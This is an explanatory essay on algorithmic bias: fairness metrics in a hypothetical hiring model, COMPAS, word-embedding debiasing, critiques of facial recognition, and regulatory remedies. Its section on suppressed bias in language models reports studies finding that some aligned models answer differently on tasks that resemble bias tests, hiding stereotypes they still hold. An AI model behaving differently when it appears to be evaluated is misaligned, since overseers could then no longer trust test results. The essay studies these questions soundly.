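| Perfect model's choices | 150 | 50 |

The error gap falls from 12 percentage points to zero, yet the perfect model rejects the same 100 capable women as the managers did. It even picks fewer women than the early model, because some of the early model's mistakes happened to favour them. More data removed the representation bias because the records of women's results contained the pattern that the early model had failed to learn. But those results came from managers who turned capable women away, so greater accuracy cannot remove the historical bias.

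An auditor who compared the model with the firm's records would find nothing wrong. The records do not show who could do the job, since nobody saw the rejected women do it. To find out, the firm would need other evidence, such as a work test for every applicant or a trial period for some applicants the model rejects.

The health software is a real example of the same problem. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in *Science*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin points out that the software's results will stay biased for as long as it predicts costs well. The repair worked because the researchers changed what the software predicted. Patients' records listed their chronic illnesses, which are a better guide to need than past spending. A technical fix can therefore undo some effects of historical bias if somebody has measured what the decision should depend on, which the imaginary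 firm has not done.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

The firm might instead ask its engineers for a fair model, but it would have to say which kind of fairness it wanted. Its managers hired 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. Suppose that a model has equal error rates for both groups: it picks 80 per cent of the people whom the managers hired and 10 per cent of those whom they rejected. If r is a group's recorded hiring rate, then:

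share of the group that the model picks = r × 0.8 + (1 − r) × 0.1

- men: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 per cent
- women: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17 per cent

The model has equal error rates for the two groups, but its selection rates differ by 14 percentage points. This difference is the gap between the groups' recorded hiring rates (0.2) multiplied by the gap between the rates at which the model picks hired people (0.8) and rejected people (0.1). It disappears only if the two groups have the same recorded rate, or if the model picks hired and rejected people at the same rate, which would make it useless as a predictor.

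Equal selection rates have the opposite effect. If the firm requires 100 men and 100 women, the model must reject at least 50 of the 150 men the managers hired, a false negative rate of at least 33 per cent. It can accept all 50 women they hired, a false negative rate of zero, but must then add 50 women they rejected.

Those 50 women count as errors only because the managers' decisions count as correct. All 50 could be among the 100 capable women whom the managers turned away. If the firm could measure ability, it could choose 150 people from each group and satisfy both kinds of fairness. But if discrimination at school had left fewer women able to do the job, the conflict would remain even with a perfect test of ability.

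A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that its accuracy was the same across groups. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that mathematics cannot settle such disagreements, because the choice between measures of fairness depends on what each mistake does to people. Wrongly rejecting a résumé ends the applicant's chance, while wrongly accepting one gives the employer a little extra work. In a criminal court, a wrongly high score can keep someone locked up.

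### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues, who work in fields from computer science to sociology and law, argue more broadly that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of the software it uses. They describe five "traps" for researchers who try to build fair software. Most of their examples concern risk scores that help judges decide whom to release before trial.

- The framing trap is to test the software but not the people who act on it. Suppose that a program recommends release for 60 of 100 Black defendants and 60 of 100 white ones, and that a judge overrules a quarter of the recommendations for Black defendants and none of the others. The program is even-handed, but the court releases 45 Black and 60 white defendants.
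- The portability trap is to reuse a method in a place where its assumptions do not hold. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but even two courts can have different concerns about fairness.
- The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the full meaning of fairness. American law forbids an employer to fire someone because of race but may allow it to fire the same person for another reason, and a formula that compares only outcomes cannot distinguish the two. The 80 per cent rule that Sweeney used is likewise just the start of a legal test, which goes on to ask whether the job requires the practice and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well.
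- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how the software changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. A score for dangerousness may also draw attention away from purposes of punishment that have no score, such as rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts with a model and adds more and more of its surroundings never gets to ask whether anyone should build it.

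British police searches illustrate the framing trap, since some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead.

Selbst and colleagues want designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in what they model and test, and to avoid building new software where the setting is too complex to model. They do not reject mathematical definitions of fairness. They argue from examples and earlier studies of technology, so their paper does not show how often each trap causes harm. Their advice is also expensive to follow, because a program that takes proper account of one court will not suit the next, and the developer must repeat much of the work for each customer.

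### Gender in words after a repair

A fix can also fail for purely technical reasons if it removes only the sign of bias that its designers measure. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this with fixes to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers called a vector. A program learns the vectors from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It also learns stereotypes from the text, and one embedding trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

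Researchers had measured this bias with a simple formula:

gender bias of a word = word's vector · (vector for "he" − vector for "she")

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. A positive total means the word is closer to "he", and a negative one means it is closer to "she". Hard debiasing, a repair from 2016, changed the vectors so that the total was zero for words such as "nurse", which have no gender by definition. GN-GloVe, from 2018, trained new vectors that keep most of the gender information in a single number, which users can leave out.

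After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", words that also used to lean towards "she". To test how much information about gender these similarities preserve, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and used a program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way each had originally leaned, and tested it on 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in either test.

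| Test | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Occupations showed the same pattern. The more an occupation had originally leaned towards men, the more male-leaning words it had among its neighbours. The correlation was 0.75 before hard debiasing and 0.61 after it.

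Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the repairs mostly hide the bias. They tested heavily stereotyped words, so their evidence is strongest for those. It shows that a program can recover the hidden information, but not that any product does. They warn that a résumé classifier could ignore "he" and "she" but still learn to favour men through other words associated with men. The imaginary firm's model could repeat the managers' choices in this way even if its input left out applicants' gender.

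### Suppressed bias in language models

Modern language models go through further training, called alignment, that teaches them, among other things, to avoid prejudiced answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that alignment often suppresses a stereotype in some answers but leaves the underlying association in place.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested models on tasks that varied in how much they looked like a bias test. A neutral model scores about 0.5, and a stereotyped one scores higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 when it answered questions, a strong lean against stereotypes. But Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini both showed large gaps between tasks that resembled a bias test and tasks that did not. Two versions of Grok-4.1 averaged more than 0.82 and showed no such gap. The paper attributes the difference to alignment, though models from different companies differ in many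 other ways.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) provides better evidence by comparing models with and without alignment. It examined how they interpret the words "black" and "white", which can mean colours or races. In ambiguous sentences, base models, which have had no alignment, were equally likely to represent either meaning internally. Aligned models were 52.2 per cent less likely to represent race. The paper argues that a model that does not recognise race cannot avoid using a racial stereotype, and it proposes making models more aware of race. This is the reverse of hard debiasing, which tries to delete information about a group. The argument also casts doubt on the idea that a company can prevent bias just by withdrawing a label.

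*Fair Outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that models whose decisions were fair still represented demographic groups internally. It leaves open whether developers should remove this information, which may have legitimate uses. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several ways of telling a model to avoid bias, and none consistently broke the link between the model's original bias and its later answers. With one instruction, the correlation between the two stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. With another, which used anti-stereotypes, it ranged from −0.80 to 0.87.

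*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its training method greatly narrowed the difference between "he" and "she" when a model filled in the pronoun for a nurse or a doctor at a famous hospital. Gonen and Goldberg's work is a reason for caution, because the gap between pronouns can shrink while other associations survive.

Suppressing biased output may be enough for some purposes. A job applicant benefits when a model treats Black-identifying and white-identifying names alike, as GPT-5.4-mini did in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, even if biased associations remain inside the model. Those associations could still affect its output on tasks that nobody has tested.

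### Whether accuracy is the right goal

Other critics question the purpose of repairs more than their effectiveness. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, the legal scholar Julia Powles warned against "seductive diversions" in discussions of AI, including abstract puzzles that leave out the power of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. She and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2018 that correcting bias can also divert attention from whether a system should exist.

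Later events give this argument mixed support. The think tank ITIF used the accuracy of the best face matching software to dismiss critics in general, as Powles and Nissenbaum would have expected. But Microsoft withdrew its gender labels four years after making them more accurate, so the improvement did not end the debate over whether to use them.

Six months before Gender Shades appeared, the programmer Nabil Hassein published *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017). He sympathised with Buolamwini's wish to remove bias from software, but asked who would gain from systems that reliably identify Black people. Police face recognition databases already covered half of American adults, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, suggested that Black people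 demand a ban on police use. He also encouraged programmers to develop ways to fool the software, such as glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras.

In the Daily Beast opinion piece *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, the writer Samudzi asked why Black people would fight to make their faces "more legible to a system designed to police us". After reports that Google had collected scans of dark-skinned people to improve a phone feature, the activist Malkia Cyril said nobody should aim to make such technology easier to use against people of colour, according to MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*.

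Hassein thought that poor recognition might give Black people some temporary protection. NIST's later results on American mugshots weaken this part of his case, because the software was least likely to miss a match for Black people but more likely to match them wrongly. Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit after such a mistake. Hassein's main argument, however, does not depend on errors. Software with fewer false positives would spare some innocent people, but it would also identify protesters more reliably. Anyone who objects to police identifying protesters this way has a reason to oppose the fix, unless the law also limits how police use the software.

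### Harm in institutions and markets

In Social Science Bites' *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), Noble attributes the problem to the advertising business behind search. She says that companies adjust or demote particular results after critics like her complain, but that these changes cannot turn an advertising company into a group of libraries and scholars that looks for the best knowledge.

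The contrast between Google's results for "CEO" and "CEO United States" fits her claim that companies fix what critics point out. It is weaker evidence for her explanation, since a company with no advertising might also fix one search at a time because a general solution is harder.

Benjamin's 2019 book *Race After Technology* has a chapter, subtitled "Do Fixes Fix Us?", on well-meant technology. She coined the term "New Jim Code" for automated systems that deepen racial discrimination while appearing neutral. The name alludes to Jim Crow, the laws and customs that segregated Black Americans. In her description, quoted in an E3W review, some of these designs openly reinforce hierarchies, many repeat social divisions by ignoring them, and others "aim to fix racial bias but end up doing the opposite".

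In her Science commentary, Benjamin imagines the health software in use in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cancer, went to a segregated ward at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, a program that did not use race as an input would still have rated her need as low, and the hospital would have sent her home. Benjamin argues that if institutions valued Black people more, their care would not "cost less", and the same tool might work similarly for everyone.

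This explains where the bias came from, but it doesn't justify continuing to use cost while institutions change, and Benjamin doesn't say it does. She praises the researchers who found a better measure, and she says in Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023) that technology "can play a role" if people take the social infrastructure seriously. Mullainathan writes that better algorithms will not resolve the deep, structural bias in American society. They disagree less about the health software than about how to respond to it, with Mullainathan wanting a regulated market in better algorithms and Benjamin wanting scrutiny of the hospitals.

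### What refusal leaves in place

Defenders of automated systems usually answer calls to refuse them by arguing that people were already making biased decisions. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan says that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decision-making. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, applies this argument to a hiring tool that Amazon trained on its own past decisions. She compares anger at the tool to blaming a mirror for showing a bruise, because the human judgement Amazon would return to is the source of the bias.

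The reply is convincing only where people would take over the system's task. If the imaginary firm scraps its model, the managers who rejected 100 capable women will make the choice again, so it is fair to compare the model with them. If a railway removes gender recognition from its ticket machines, nobody has to guess passengers' gender instead, so the fair comparison is with machines without it.

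Benjamin warns that automated systems can discriminate far more widely than a biased individual. The type of health software that Mullainathan studied has affected roughly 100 million people. In hiring, an applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that does not help if every employer has bought the same program.

Defenders of partial repairs add that people need help now. A sick patient who needs extra care this year can't wait for hospitals to overcome racism. An article on prisons in the British magazine Prospect argues that people who make "less oppressive algorithms" are still helping an unjust system to continue. It quotes Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer in Illinois, who says that abolition means shrinking the system as much as possible even before anyone can end it. Her argument has force against software that helps to jail people, but little against a programme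 of extra health care, which hardly anyone wants to abolish.

An auditor can measure a system's errors without supporting its use. The Gender Shades results contributed to the large fall in error rates in 2018, and campaigners also used them to oppose the technology. The American Civil Liberties Union published a letter in which Amazon shareholders cited the results and asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville later restricted or banned the technology. But an accuracy audit is a stronger argument for a pause than for a permanent ban, because a company can respond by improving its software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation avoided this weakness in 2025 by opposing police use of face recognition even if it were fully accurate.

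### Remedies beyond code

Mullainathan's own proposal depends on what he calls "proper regulation", which he said in 2019 did not exist. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors would examine it. Financial firms already keep such records without losing their commercial secrets. Such an agency could have demanded the company records that Sweeney lacked. The British government's 2026 plan to require independent bias tests of police face recognition is a narrower version of the idea. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, also argue that using an algorithm forces its owners to be specific about trade-offs between values, which a human decision-maker can leave vague.

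Auditors could also examine the institution instead of the software. Benjamin calls for tools that assess how institutions produce risk, and Logg wants organisations to use algorithms to find out how their own staff make decisions. In the hiring example, a model trained on the managers' choices would be a poor tool for recruiting, but the gap between 30 and 10 per cent would be a good reason to investigate. Benjamin cautions that rules alone do little. In 2017 journalists placed housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded groups such as African Americans, and the company approved them within minutes, even though its own policy prohibited them.

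Noble wants more search engines, each with a clear purpose, including ad-free ones run by librarians, scholars and teachers. According to DataIQ's *Algorithms of Oppression review*, she has sketched one called the Imagine Engine. It would arrange results on something like a colour wheel by whether they are commercial, non-commercial, entertainment or sexual, and let users block racist or sexist pages. Someone would have to classify those pages, and librarians have made serious classification mistakes. Noble notes that the Library of Congress subject headings and the Dewey Decimal System misrepresented women, Black people, Jewish people and Roma. But anyone can read a library's headings and object to them, which is not true of Google's ranking. A harder problem is that a public search engine would help only people who chose to use it.

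For that reason Noble also wants rules for the companies that people already use. In the 2024 interview she compares them to car makers and drug companies, which face fines and sometimes have to withdraw dangerous products, and to oil companies, which must clean up their spills. In her book she goes further and calls for breaking up monopolies such as Google. Fines would require a legal definition of harm, which is easier to write for an advertisement that excludes Black tenants than for a page of search results.

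Limits on use are the only one of these remedies that would still apply if the software were perfect. They can be laws, such as Hassein's proposed ban on police use, or company promises. Promises have proved easy to interpret narrowly. IBM gave up only "general-purpose" face recognition and later won British work on police face matching. A law that banned a specific activity, such as searching for people in video of a protest, would be harder to interpret narrowly than a promise about a type of product.
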